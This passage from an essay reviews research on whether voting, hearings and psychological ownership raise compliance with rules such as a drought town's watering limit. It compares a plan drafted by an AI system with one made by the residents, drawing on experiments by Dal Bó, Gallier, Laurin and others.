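One possible reason is that many Swedes had moral objections to one result or the other. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues argue that people care little about fair procedure when they hold a strong moral conviction about the outcome. Someone who believes a policy is deeply wrong already has a standard for judging it, and if the authority adopts it anyway, she may conclude that something is wrong with the authority.

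A grant summary on the research-funding website Grantome describes a study to test this idea on *Gonzales v. Oregon*, a US Supreme Court case about whether the attorney general or the states should decide on physician-assisted suicide. Most Americans think the Court's procedures are fair, so the procedural account predicts that they will accept the ruling whichever way it goes. Skitka's account predicts that people with strong moral views on assisted suicide will judge the ruling by its content.

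The policing experiment also supports this, because moral agreement with a punished act reduced the legitimacy of the police more than fair procedure increased it. Esaiasson and colleagues also cite survey experiments by Earle and Siegrist in Switzerland and the United States, in which procedure made no difference once the issue was important to the people affected. But importance is different from moral conviction. The gardener may care a great deal about her vegetables without thinking that a three-night limit is immoral. If the plan cut off poorer streets first, her objection would be closer to a moral one, and a hearing would probably do little to reconcile her to it.

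### Losers' consent and the water plan

The break-even model, whose figures are all invented, shows how large an effect procedure would need to have. Suppose that 75% of residents who like a plan comply with it, and 50% of those who dislike it do. If 40% of residents like the AI system's plan, compliance is 0.40 × 75 + 0.60 × 50 = 60%, the same as before. If residents instead vote for their own plan and 60% of them like it, compliance rises to 65% because more people like the plan. The Swedish scenarios fixed the result separately from the procedure, so they leave out this advantage of voting.

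The residents' weaker plan needs about 72% compliance to break even, so taking part in the vote would have to add about another 7 points by itself, or nearly 30% of the 25-point gap between winners and losers. If voting has half the effect of winning, as in most of the Swedish experiments, compliance reaches 77.5%, well above the break-even point. If it has almost no effect, as in the survey about begging, the plan falls short. The experiments measured what people said they would accept, which may overstate what they would do.

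A hearing on the AI system's plan needs a smaller rise in compliance to be worthwhile. The plan keeps its full value of 100, so if holding the hearing uses resources worth 5, a 5-point rise in compliance is enough to make up for it. But in the laboratory everyone in the voice condition was personally invited to speak, and most residents will never go to a hearing. If speaking raised compliance by 12.5 points, half the gap between winners and losers, but only among the one resident in ten who spoke, compliance across the town would rise by little more than 1 point. The hearing would then be worthwhile only if residents who stayed at home also felt better about the plan because their neighbours had spoken, or because they could have gone themselves.

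## Do people follow a rule better when they voted on it?

The gardener can only try to persuade the councillors at a hearing, but in a referendum she and her neighbours make the rule themselves. If taking part makes people readier to obey, the effect should therefore be clearest when they vote on the rule. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1835 that consulting the whole people on a law greatly increases the law's authority.

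Economists have tested the idea in games where each player can earn more by letting others cooperate. Markussen and Tyran (2023) review these experiments in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*. They use "dividend of democracy" to mean the extra cooperation a rule produces because people voted for it rather than having it imposed on them. Cooperating costs players real money, so the games are closer to the sprinkler problem than the Swedish experiments are, in which people only said how willing they were to comply.

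### Cooperative groups vote for cooperative rules

If more households obey the three-night watering limit in a town that voted for it than in a town whose council imposed it, the difference may come from who lives in each town rather than from the vote. Suppose 80% of thrifty households obey any watering rule and 40% of other households do. Compliance will be 70% in a town where three-quarters of households are thrifty and 60% in a town where half are. The thriftier town is also more likely to pass the limit in a referendum. Researchers call this a selection effect, meaning that people who live under a rule they voted for differ from people who live under an imposed one and would have behaved differently anyway.

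Putting people into groups at random doesn't solve the problem, because some groups will contain more cooperative people by luck, and those groups will tend to vote for the rule.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, got round this by letting everyone vote and then having a computer ignore some of the votes. They put 276 Brown University undergraduates into groups of four. For ten rounds, each student played against a randomly chosen member of her group, and both picked one of two actions, which amounted to cooperating or defecting. Then the group voted on whether to change the payoffs for another ten rounds by taking 12 points from anyone who defected against a cooperator. (The experimenters never called this a fine, to keep the wording neutral.)

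| Your action | Your partner's action | Your points without the fine | Your points with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 10 | 10 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 60 | 48 |
| Defect | Defect | 40 | 40 |

Without the fine, a student earns more points by defecting, whatever her partner does. With the fine, she earns more by matching her partner's choice. But cooperating still risks leaving her with 10 points, so a selfish student would cooperate only if she were about 94% sure that her partner would too.

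After the vote, the computer chose at random whether to count it. If the vote counted, the majority decided whether to bring in the fine, and the computer broke ties. If not, the computer made that choice at random. Students learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, but not how many people had supported it. Dal Bó and colleagues could then compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs, but differed in whether their group or the computer had made the choice.

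### What the vote added

A small majority, 147 of the 276, voted for the fine. The table gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round after the vote, with the number of students in brackets.

| Student's own vote | Group adopted the fine | Computer imposed the fine | Group rejected the fine | Computer left the fine out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% (55) | 58% (33) | 24% (25) | 24% (34) |
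| Against the fine | 41% (17) | 42% (31) | 15% (55) | 4% (26) |
| Everyone | 72% (72) | 50% (64) | 18% (80) | 15% (60) |

Among supporters of the fine, 82% cooperated when their group had adopted it and 58% when the computer had imposed it. Selection can't explain that gap, because all of these students had voted for the fine. Among opponents, the vote made no difference in this round.

Groups that adopted the fine cooperated about 55 points more than groups that rejected it (72.2% against 17.5%). Dal Bó and colleagues split this difference into three parts:

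1. Selection accounts for 4 points. Supporters made up 76% of the students in groups that adopted the fine but only 31% in groups that rejected it. If the rejecting groups had contained as many supporters, their cooperation would have risen from 17.5% to about 22%.
2. The fine itself accounts for 36 points. This is how much cooperation rose when the computer imposed the fine, after adjusting for the higher share of supporters in the groups that adopted it.
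3. The remaining 14 points are the premium for choosing the fine. They make its effect about 40% larger than when the computer imposed it.

The article's own cooperation rates in fact give 35 points for the fine and 15 for the premium, a slip that changes nothing important.

A city choosing between a vote and a decree might prefer a simpler comparison of cooperation under the fine. When the group had adopted the fine, 72% cooperated. If the computer had imposed it on groups with the same mix of supporters and opponents, about 54% would have cooperated. An 18-point gain would exceed the 12 points the residents' weaker water plan needs to break even.

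The effect also lasted. Among supporters, the vote raised cooperation by an estimated 20 to 32 points in each of the ten rounds, though the estimates for single rounds are rough. Opponents began to respond too, and by the third round after the vote, those whose group had adopted the fine were about 31 points more likely to cooperate than those on whom the computer had imposed it. This gap lasted until the sixth round and then faded. Dal Bó and colleagues think opponents responded partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated. In the drought town, a resident who voted against the limit might likewise start keeping to it after a few weeks of seeing her neighbours' lawns turn brown.

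Some of the premium might be annoyance at a wasted vote, because students under an imposed fine had voted too and then learned that the computer had ignored their votes. Residents of a town that never held a vote wouldn't feel that annoyance. The results without the fine count against this explanation, since supporters cooperated equally often whether the group or the computer had kept it out. Still, a computer that chooses at random is an odd stand-in for an authority like the AI system in the drought town, which picked its plan because the plan saved water.

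### Three ways a vote could raise compliance

Markussen and Tyran distinguish three channels through which a vote might produce more cooperation: selection, signalling and motivation.

A city can't use selection to improve compliance with a given plan, because its residents are the same people whether or not it holds a referendum. If they are thrifty, they will also be thrifty under a decree.

The signal a vote sends is more useful. If most residents vote for the watering limit, each learns that most of the others probably intend to follow it. A resident who doesn't want to be the only one with a brown lawn may then turn off her sprinklers. But a city might be able to send the same signal by publishing a poll.

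The acceptance argument requires that helping to make a rule motivates people to follow it, an effect that polling them can't replace. People may feel more bound by a rule they helped to make, perhaps because they think it more legitimate or because deciding together makes them identify more with the group.

To separate signalling from motivation, Dal Bó and colleagues reran the experiment with 148 new students. This time, the computer told students whether at least two or at most two people in their group had voted for the fine. When the computer imposed the fine, 62.5% of supporters who knew that at least two people had voted for it cooperated, compared with 82% when the group had adopted it by vote. By this estimate, information explains only about a fifth of the gap. The 82% came from sessions held three years earlier, but with similar students in the same laboratory.

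Dal Bó and colleagues also reasoned that if the vote works by revealing what others will do, students who are better at strategic thinking should respond to it more. The opposite happened on one measure, maths scores on the university entrance test. Supporters with low scores cooperated 49 points more under a fine that their group had chosen, while those with high scores cooperated about equally often whether or not their group had chosen it. This fits poorly with that explanation and suggests that a vote may not affect everyone, although the groups are small.

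A fourth possibility, between signalling and motivation, is that a shared decision simply gives people an obvious plan to follow, since under the fine everyone does well if everyone expects cooperation. *The Democracy Effect*, a later paper by Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, is consistent with this. It confirmed the effect in the 2010 data with a new statistical method, but found none in a new experiment where people worked at a task and their pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort. If a vote made people more dutiful in general, it should have worked there too. The drought town is more like the 2010 experiment, because watering is a shared problem. A referendum might not improve compliance with a rule that mainly benefits the household obeying it, such as one requiring people to insulate their own pipes.

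### When breaking the rule still pays

In Fresno, under the usual inspectors, the expected penalty was too small to deter a household that cared only about money. Economists call a rule with such a weak penalty "mild law". The fine at Brown was stronger, because it made cooperating the best response to a partner who cooperates.

Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*, used a game where people could contribute to a common pot to study a law with penalties too mild to deter free-riding. The law didn't achieve compliance when the experimenters imposed it, but it worked much better when the participants chose it themselves. People who saw others vote for the law expected more cooperation, and they tended to comply when they expected many others to, so votes probably raised compliance partly by signalling that others would cooperate. Tyran and Feld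 report in an earlier version of the paper that severe sanctions stopped free-riding almost completely, which leaves little for a vote to add.

Tyran and Feld asked participants to state in advance what they would do after each possible referendum result. This avoids some selection problems, but people may act differently once they face an actual result. Gallier (2017), in *Democracy and compliance in public goods games*, therefore used their mild law and overrode votes at random. His participants in Mannheim played in groups of three. Each had 20 units to keep or put in a shared pot, and every unit in the pot paid half a unit to each member. Putting in all 20 therefore cost a person a net 10 units. The law required everyone to put in all 20 but fined those who didn't only 4 units, so a selfish player would still put in nothing.

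About 73% of participants voted for the rule. In the first round after the vote, people contributed an average of 16.1 units where their group had adopted the rule and 7.9 where their group had rejected it. Of the 8.2-unit difference, the rule accounted for 7.1, selection for 0.2, and the vote itself for 1.0. Learning how the majority had voted made almost no difference. The effect of the vote itself was not statistically significant, but its standard error was 3.6, so the experiment can't rule out a large effect in either direction.

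A direct comparison between voted and imposed rules looks somewhat better for voting. People who knew that the majority wanted the rule contributed 16.1 units when the vote had brought it in. With the same mix of supporters and opponents, they would have contributed about 14.3 when the computer had imposed it. Those are 80% and 71% of the full contribution, a gain of 9 points. That would be enough to justify a vote on the AI system's own plan if holding the vote meant losing 5 points, but not enough to reach the 12 points needed to justify the residents' weaker plan. The gain could still be due to chance.

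### What happens to the people who lose the vote?

Accounts of Gallier's experiment differ on the people who voted against the rule and lost. The abstract of the original 2017 version doesn't mention them. Markussen and Tyran write that voting had a positive effect on the rule's supporters and an equally strong negative effect on these outvoted opponents.

The review seems to have this result backwards. In Gallier's revised text of 2019, overruled opponents contributed 14.7 units when the vote brought in the rule, but only 2.0 when the computer imposed it and told them that the majority had wanted it. Supporters contributed between 16 and 17 units in both cases. The abstract of the 2020 journal version also concludes that people are more willing to comply with a rule they dislike if a majority decided on it.

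This is encouraging for losers' consent, but the figure of 2.0 comes from only four people. Another 13 opponents faced an imposed rule without hearing how the others had voted, and they contributed 9.8 units. The gap between 9.8 and 14.7 could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that opponents didn't rebel against the majority. It is much less certain that the vote won them over.

A later experiment at Hamburg University, with 280 participants, found a similar pattern with elected leaders. It used almost the same game as the one at Brown, but each group had a leader who decided whether to introduce the fine, and the computer sometimes overrode the leader. When an elected leader introduced the fine, 64% of the 14 people who hadn't wanted it cooperated in the next round, compared with 40% of the 10 people when the computer introduced it. The difference was smaller among people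 who had wanted the fine, with 94% cooperating when the leader introduced it and 82% when the computer did. In groups with a randomly chosen leader, about 80% cooperated whether the leader or the computer had introduced the fine.

Supporters responded more strongly to the vote at Brown, but opponents did in Mannheim and Hamburg. Supporters in the later experiments may have already been cooperating so much that a vote couldn't raise their cooperation much further. The difference could also be due to chance, because there were so few opponents.

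A vote can also reduce cooperation. In the Hamburg experiment, only 25% of the group cooperated when an elected leader rejected the fine, compared with 56% when the computer left it out. Tyran and Feld likewise found that contributions fell when voters rejected a rule in a referendum. A council that loses a vote on a watering limit may see more watering than if it had never proposed the limit.

### A mixed record

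Markussen and Tyran list about two dozen papers that report a dividend of democracy. They list another 11 with mixed or statistically insignificant results, and five, including Gallier's, with null or negative ones, especially for overruled minorities. They conclude that the dividend isn't a "stylized fact", economists' term for a regularity that appears reliably enough to take for granted.

A count like this gives only a rough picture. Markussen and Tyran don't pool the effect sizes, and journals may be more likely to publish studies that find a dividend than studies that don't. Many of the positive studies also couldn't separate the effect of voting from selection or signalling. For example, the review counts among the successes a 2010 experiment on letting players reward and punish one another. The experimenters overrode some votes at random, and according to a later researcher, whether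 the vote counted made no significant difference.

*Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 76 groups of five played 25 rounds of a game where each person could contribute up to 10 units. In some groups, members voted every round on whether to share the proceeds equally or favour those who had contributed more or less than average. When voting was free, they contributed 7.0 units on average, compared with 3.9 in groups that always shared equally. But the groups that voted mostly chose to reward contributors, which gives people a selfish reason to contribute. The experimenters didn't impose that reward on any groups, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from voting.

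It is more informative about the cost of participation. When voting cost 3 units, people abstained 40% of the time, up from 2% when it was free, and contributions averaged only 5.1. Abstainers earned more than active voters in the same group because they benefited from the rule without paying to vote. After subtracting the cost of voting, each person's return from the pot was barely higher than in the groups that never voted (8.5 against 7.8 units), and that difference could be due to chance. The break-even model treated the cost of participation as a fixed sum, but these results suggest that high costs can also reduce the gain in compliance that was supposed to offset them.

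Voting seems to improve compliance more under some conditions. Markussen and Tyran describe an experiment in which voting raised contributions only when people could also talk and make promises, even though nobody could enforce the promises. They also think small groups help, though economists have rarely tested groups anywhere near the size of a town.

### Culture

Björn Vollan and colleagues repeated Tyran and Feld's experiment with students and workers in China and found the opposite of the Swiss result. People cooperated most when the experimenters imposed the rule. The researchers attribute this to the importance of authoritarian norms in China. If they are right, the same referendum could improve compliance in one country and reduce it in another, because people differ in who they think is entitled to make rules.

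That would be consistent with Weber's view that belief in legitimacy doesn't depend on having a say. But the two countries differ in many ways besides their attitudes to authority, and comparing two experiments can't show which difference matters.

Results from elsewhere don't show a consistent difference between rich democracies and other countries. In Uganda, groups cooperated more under monitors they had elected than under randomly chosen ones, while an observational study in Liberia found no gain from democratic choice. Markussen and Tyran accept that culture probably matters but say researchers know little about which parts of it do.

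### Outside the laboratory

Field studies deal with real villages and real taxes, though few of them isolate the effect of a vote on obedience.

The economist Benjamin Olken ran a field experiment in Indonesian villages on how to choose local projects. Markussen and Tyran report that villagers were more satisfied with projects chosen by direct vote than with those chosen by local elites. This supports the claim that participation increases acceptance in a real community, where people had to live with the result. But satisfaction isn't compliance, since villagers who are happy with a new well may still not help repair it.

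Andrew Beath and colleagues also ran an experiment on direct democracy in Afghanistan, and Markussen and Tyran list their paper among those with mixed or insignificant results, so what worked in Indonesia may not work in every village. But the study was about how communities allocate resources, so it is weak evidence on whether people obey rules they voted for.

Evidence from Switzerland concerns actual obedience. Bruno Frey found less tax evasion in cantons where citizens take a greater part in government, and Gallier cites an earlier study that points the same way. Paying tax is like keeping to a watering limit, because cheating is tempting and the authorities miss much of it. But the cantons did not get their constitutions at random, so this evidence has the same selection problem on a larger scale. Citizens who trust one another may both demand more referendums and pay more of their taxes.

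Irrigation is the closest case to the drought town. Dal Bó and colleagues cite Pranab Bardhan's finding that farmers are less likely to break irrigation rules they wrote themselves. These are real water rules, and the farmers have crops at stake. But the villages where farmers can agree on rules may be the ones where they would have followed anyone's rules. Farmers may also write better rules than an official would, for instance by giving each field water when its crop needs it. The extra compliance would then come from their local knowledge rather than from having had a say.

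## Do people resist what others choose for them?

Farmers who write their own irrigation rules may obey them because the rules feel like theirs (psychological ownership), because they want to believe the evenings they spent arguing were worth it (effort justification), and because no official took a choice away from them, which they might have resented (reactance). All three would make residents more likely to accept their own water plan than the AI system's. But people also tend to talk themselves into liking what they can't change, which would make the AI system's plan easier to accept.

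### Feeling that a rule is one's own

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is one's own, whoever legally owns it. Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, in *The State of Psychological Ownership*, trace it to people's wish to affect their surroundings, express who they are, and have a place to dwell. The overview *Psychological Ownership* lists three ways the feeling develops: controlling a thing, investing oneself in it, and knowing it intimately.

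A resident who helped to draft the water plan had some control over its contents, gave up her evenings to work on it, and knows why it allows watering on Tuesdays. Someone who only voted on the plan had very little control over it and may not have read it.

The best-known experiments on the second route are in Norton, Mochon and Ariely's *The IKEA effect* (2012). In one, some people assembled an IKEA storage box and others received the same box ready-made. Coglode's *We'll pay disproportionately more for something we've helped create*, a short summary for marketers, reports that 52 people took part and that the builders would pay 63% more for the box. Info Nexus' *The IKEA Effect* gives the amounts as 78 cents for the builders and 48 cents for the others. In another experiment, people who folded origami cranes and frogs valued their own at nearly five times what others would pay for them.

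Norton and colleagues found that the effect faded when people failed to finish the task, or built something and then destroyed it. A resident whose proposal the council rejects is in much the same position. If the comparison holds, ownership will mostly strengthen the commitment of people who got their way, while the acceptance argument depends most on the commitment of those who didn't.

Ownership can also do harm. The amateurs in these experiments thought their creations were worth about as much as experts', and expected other people to agree. Residents might overrate their own plan and vote down a better one the following year. Management researchers have used psychological ownership to explain both why employees promote changes and why they resist them.

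Bidding 30 cents more for a box is very different from letting a lawn die. The builder also made the whole box, while each resident contributes a small part of a plan that thousands of people share.

### A little control over an algorithm

If control creates attachment, a small amount of it might be enough to get people to accept a plan that a machine wrote. The psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found something like this in experiments where people forecast students' test scores and could rely on either a statistical model or their own judgement. Participants were more willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and how much they could adjust them made relatively little difference.

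The drought town could do the same by having the AI system set the limit at three nights a week and letting each household choose which three. This would cause little trouble unless every household chose the same night and the water pressure dropped.

But Dietvorst's participants could choose whether to use a tool, while a household can't decline the watering limit. The gardener may be glad to choose which nights she waters and still object to having only three.

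The same reasoning applies when residents edit a plan that an AI system has drafted. If a sense of ownership depends on control, effort and knowledge, residents who rewrite half the plan should feel that it is partly theirs, while those who only click "approve" should feel very little ownership.

### Liking what one has suffered for

Town meetings are often tedious, and one theory suggests that this could make people value them more. In 1959, the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills told female students they had to pass a screening to join a discussion group about sex. Some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, while others read much milder words or nothing. They all then listened to a recording of a group discussion that the researchers had made as dull as they could. The women who had gone through the embarrassing screening rated the discussion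 more highly than the others did.

Aronson and Mills explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict. "I humiliated myself to join this group" conflicts with "this group is boring". The student can't undo the humiliation, so she decides that the group is interesting. A resident who has sat through three evening meetings about sprinkler schedules might, for a similar reason, decide that the plan is good.

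Later evidence has cast doubt on the theory. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated another classic dissonance experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In this kind of experiment, people write an essay defending a position they disagree with, and some of them feel free to refuse. The theory predicts that these people will move further towards the position they defended, because they can't tell themselves that somebody made them do it.

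The results did not support this prediction. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, people's attitudes changed whether or not they had acted by choice. This is a problem for the acceptance argument, which depends on people being more committed to what they freely chose. In a reply to critics, Sleegers (2024) and other members of the team said that dissonance research in general uses samples that are too small and lacks open-science practices.

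They did not repeat Aronson and Mills's experiment, so effort justification may still be real. But the theory behind it now has weaker support, and a city would be unwise to lengthen its meetings in the hope that residents will value the plan more. Effort also keeps people away, as the cost of voting did in the experiment by Salahshour and colleagues, and it can't make people value a plan they put no effort into.

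### Wanting what somebody has forbidden

Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, published in 1966, is about the urge to restore a freedom that one feels somebody has taken away. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes one of the founding experiments, in which people choosing a record as a gift rated one record as much more desirable after learning that they couldn't have it. Similarly, the gardener might not have cared about watering on Tuesdays until the plan forbade it.

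Researchers can't observe the urge directly. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, write that its motivational nature remains largely an assumption. Researchers usually show people a message, ask how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated they feel, and have them write down their thoughts, which raters sort into supportive, neutral and negative. Someone who thinks the message is wrong could score high without feeling any threat to her freedom.

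Other questionnaires measure how prone people are to reactance in general. The trial *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* used a common 11-item scale with statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me."

Pooled results suggest that reactance is real but modest. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies and found that language which threatened people's freedom increased reactance, with a correlation of 0.20, so wording explained about 4% of the variation in reactance. Angrier people were somewhat harder to persuade, with a correlation of −0.23 between anger and persuasion.

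Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Words that trigger*, which covered 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants, though results varied a great deal between studies. The researchers compared commands such as "must" with suggestions such as "consider" (Petrova, 2026, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*). Reactance was consistently linked to weaker persuasion, but the link was fairly small.

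These findings are useful to whoever writes the city's leaflets, but they don't help much in deciding who should make the rule, because an elected council, a referendum committee and an AI system can all use commanding phrases like "you must".

Mother Jones (2026) reports a survey of more than 3,000 Germans about rules more like the water plan: compulsory climate measures, such as limits on thermostat settings or meat consumption. Even people who cared about climate change responded badly to being compelled. The backlash was 52% greater than against Covid rules such as mask and vaccine mandates. Agreeing with a goal evidently doesn't stop people from resenting an order to pursue it, so a resident who worries about the reservoir may still dislike the watering limit.

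Resentment of a rule can also spread to things the rule doesn't cover. In *Vaccination policy reactance*, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) ran surveys and two experiments in Germany and the United States. They found that reactance to compulsory Covid vaccination could reduce people's intention to get a flu vaccine and to follow other protective measures. In the drought town, a household might keep its sprinklers off because the city would see the use on the meter, but ignore the city's request for shorter showers, which wouldn't appear in a count of watering violations.

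A city can reduce reactance without giving anybody a say. Schumpe and Leander recommend offering people another way to get what they wanted from the forbidden behaviour. For example, a gardener who wants to grow tomatoes might hardly mind a ban on Tuesday watering if the city gave her a rain barrel.

### Making peace with what is certain

Dissonance research predicts that people will learn to like a restriction, while reactance research predicts that they will fight it. Laurin and colleagues proposed that the response depends on how certain the restriction is. Most studies in which people justified their situation dealt with things that had already happened or certainly would. In reactance studies, people could usually get around the restriction. For example, someone who couldn't have a record as a gift could still buy it in a shop.

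To test this, they told 76 undergraduates that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. A control group read nothing more. Another group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

Students who thought the law was certain liked lower limits more than the control group did. Those who thought it was only likely liked them less than the control group did, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both effects came from students who drove often. Those who rarely drove barely reacted, as one would expect if people only defend or give up freedoms they use.

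The students might instead have assumed that a law certain to pass had no opponents and was therefore sensible. To test this, the second experiment had 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. If that explanation were right, an Indian ban that was certain to pass should also have changed people's opinions, but it didn't. Compared with the control group, people who read that an American ban was certain to pass said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them. Those who read that officials might vote the ban down said it mattered more, even when the chance of that was quite small.

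The groups were small, with about 25 people per condition in the first experiment and 32 in the second. Participants gave their opinions minutes after reading about a law, and none of them had to comply by driving more slowly or putting a phone away.

If it is right, it creates a problem for participation, because asking people to vote on a rule tells them that the rule may not happen. Before the referendum, residents are in the same position as the people who read that officials might vote the ban down, and the gardener may come to value her Tuesday watering more than ever. Residents of the other town, where the council publishes the AI system's plan as final, might be calmer that spring. But once the referendum is over, if residents regard the result as settled, those who lost may start to accept it. That would help explain losers' consent without appealing to fairness.

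### After the rule takes effect

Kristin Laurin later looked for the same change in real life. Her 2018 article, *Inaugurating Rationalization*, reports three field studies of people just before and just after something took effect.

The first study concerned a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin recruited residents through Facebook advertisements. Those who answered on the Tuesday after the ban began were more positive about it than those who answered on the Tuesday before. The two groups were made up of different people, so they may have differed in other ways.

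The second study asked smokers in Ontario how much of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios, where a new law was about to forbid it. Those who answered again after the law began gave lower figures for their earlier smoking in those places than they had the first time, while those who answered again just before it began didn't change their figures. Once the law was in force, smokers may have adjusted their memories so that it seemed to restrict them less.

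The third study surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump's presidency before and shortly after his January 2017 inauguration. Attitudes became more positive once he took office, even among people who had preferred another candidate or thought he performed badly at the ceremony. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that it made no difference whether people had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him, so new information probably doesn't explain the shift.

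Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Robert Böhm found a similar pattern in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, which combines 49,674 survey responses with six experiments. The survey covered workplace smoking bans in Europe in 2005 and 2006. Opposition was stronger in countries that planned a ban for the coming year, and it fell considerably in countries such as Belgium and Scotland after their bans came in, according to the British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed* (2025).

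In the experiments, people imagined a new rule that was either planned or already in force. They were less angry with the government when the rule was already in force. This was true for a 30% tax on cars, alcohol or meat, a vaccine mandate in Britain, and a speed limit on German motorways. Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change* notes that the drop in anger was larger for the vaccine mandate than for the speed limit.

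Granulo and colleagues attribute the drop to people thinking about what they will lose before a change, and more about what society gains afterwards. When 600 people imagined a ban on driving to work, those who read that the ban was already in place reported less personal loss and thought more about its benefits. In another experiment, telling people what the ban was for reduced their anger before the ban began. A city could therefore reduce some of this anger by clearly explaining the purpose of a ban, without holding a vote.

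Imagined policies are a flawed test, though. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), people in the "already in force" groups read that the rule had been in place for a year. That also implies that the rule had caused no disaster and that nobody had repealed it, which are reasonable grounds for being less angry. These people also hadn't lived under the rule themselves, by paying the tax or taking the bus for a year.

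If repeal becomes likely, the resentment should return on Laurin's account, because people only made peace with the rule when they felt stuck with it, whereas on Granulo's they should stay fairly calm, since the burdens of the change are behind them.

### How far does this go?

Much of this evidence concerns mild restrictions such as speed limits, smoking bans and limits on bottle sales. Laurin and colleagues doubt that people would rationalise everything, even when it was certain, and give the example of a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages. The Trump study shows that the effect isn't confined to minor rules, but thinking slightly better of a president doesn't amount to consenting to his policies. Major court rulings have had uneven effects. Support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while the ruling that legalised same-sex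 marriage shifted attitudes less.

People also differ in how easily they forget what they have lost. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they were too preoccupied to think about it. A resident with a gravel yard may forget the watering limit within a month, while the gardener will remember it every time she looks at her tomatoes.

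Smart meters in Fresno made detection of violations close to certain, but residents complained until the city ended the programme. This seems to contradict the view that people accept whatever is certain, but Laurin's theory can explain it, because the policy was not certain to last even though the fines were certain. People may therefore be most likely to rationalise a policy when they have no effective way to object, which raises the question of how much their acceptance is worth in that case.

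Even a small softening could change the result of the break-even model, because the residents' plan was only slightly ahead. If compliance with the AI system's plan rose by 3 points as people got used to it, and compliance with the residents' plan stayed the same, the AI system's plan would become the better one. But compliance with the residents' plan may rise too, since outvoted residents can also get used to a rule. It is also uncertain whether people whose attitudes soften in a survey would reset their sprinkler timers.

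Of these experiments, only Dietvorst's involved an algorithm, and people may react differently when they know a machine made the choice. An AI system might also affect how final a rule seems. If it recalculated the watering schedule every week from the latest reservoir levels, residents would never have a settled rule to get used to, and they would have a new schedule to resent each time. A council that wanted residents to come to terms with the plan might do better to have the system calculate it in spring and keep it unchanged until autumn, even if that wasted some water.

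## How do people respond when an AI system decides?

People usually rate a decision as less fair and less legitimate when an AI system makes it alone than when a person does. But the difference tends to be small, and in most experiments it shrinks or disappears when a human official has the final say. This is a problem for the acceptance argument, because if an official's approval is enough for people to accept a decision, the council in the drought town can adopt the AI system's plan without asking residents for anything.

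Almost all of this research measures opinions about imaginary decisions, not compliance with real ones.

### One budget, three deciders

In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) build on an experiment that two of them ran in April 2019 with 572 members of a German volunteer panel. Everyone read a short text about how the EU divides its annual budget and saw the same pie chart of the spending. Depending on the version of the text, politicians decided the budget, an AI system decided it alone, or politicians passed a budget that an AI system had suggested.

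The budget was always the same, so any difference in the ratings came from who had set it. The AI system was rated lowest when it decided alone. Compared with people who read about politicians, people who read about the AI system thought that citizens had less influence (by about half a point on a five-point scale). They also found the process less fair and were less willing to accept the decision, each by about a third of a point. They expected the AI system to meet the budget's goals slightly less well than politicians would, even though the text had told them it would use all available data to get the best result.

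When politicians had the final say over the AI system's suggestion, people thought the process was just as fair as when politicians decided alone, and they were just as willing to accept the result. Only their rating of citizens' influence was lower, by about a quarter of a point. That rating was only 1.90 out of 5 even when politicians decided alone, so it had little room to fall.

The later experiment, with 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022, was about where to build wind turbines. In one version, a citizens' council picked possible sites. In the other, an AI system proposed them, using data that included how much local people accepted wind power. In both versions, a regional authority made the final decision.

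Lünich and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the versions also differ in how citizens take part. That makes it useful for testing the acceptance argument, since the two drought towns differ in much the same way. The citizens' council raised people's ratings of how much influence citizens had by only 0.23 points out of 5. It made no detectable difference to how fair they thought the process was. The estimated gain in their willingness to accept the decision was only 0.06 points, and is unlikely to be more than about 0.17. People's existing opinion of wind power predicted their acceptance far better than the council did, much as winning mattered more than procedure in the Swedish experiments.

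But these respondents only read about a citizens' council. Someone who had spent several evenings serving on one, or whose neighbour had, might feel more attached to its decision.

Half of the respondents also read a statement in which Germany's economics minister described energy as a weapon. The statement did not appear to make them more willing to let AI help, but it may have added little because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already put energy in the news. A council therefore can't rely on declaring a water emergency to win support for an AI system's plan.

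### How much does the human have to do?

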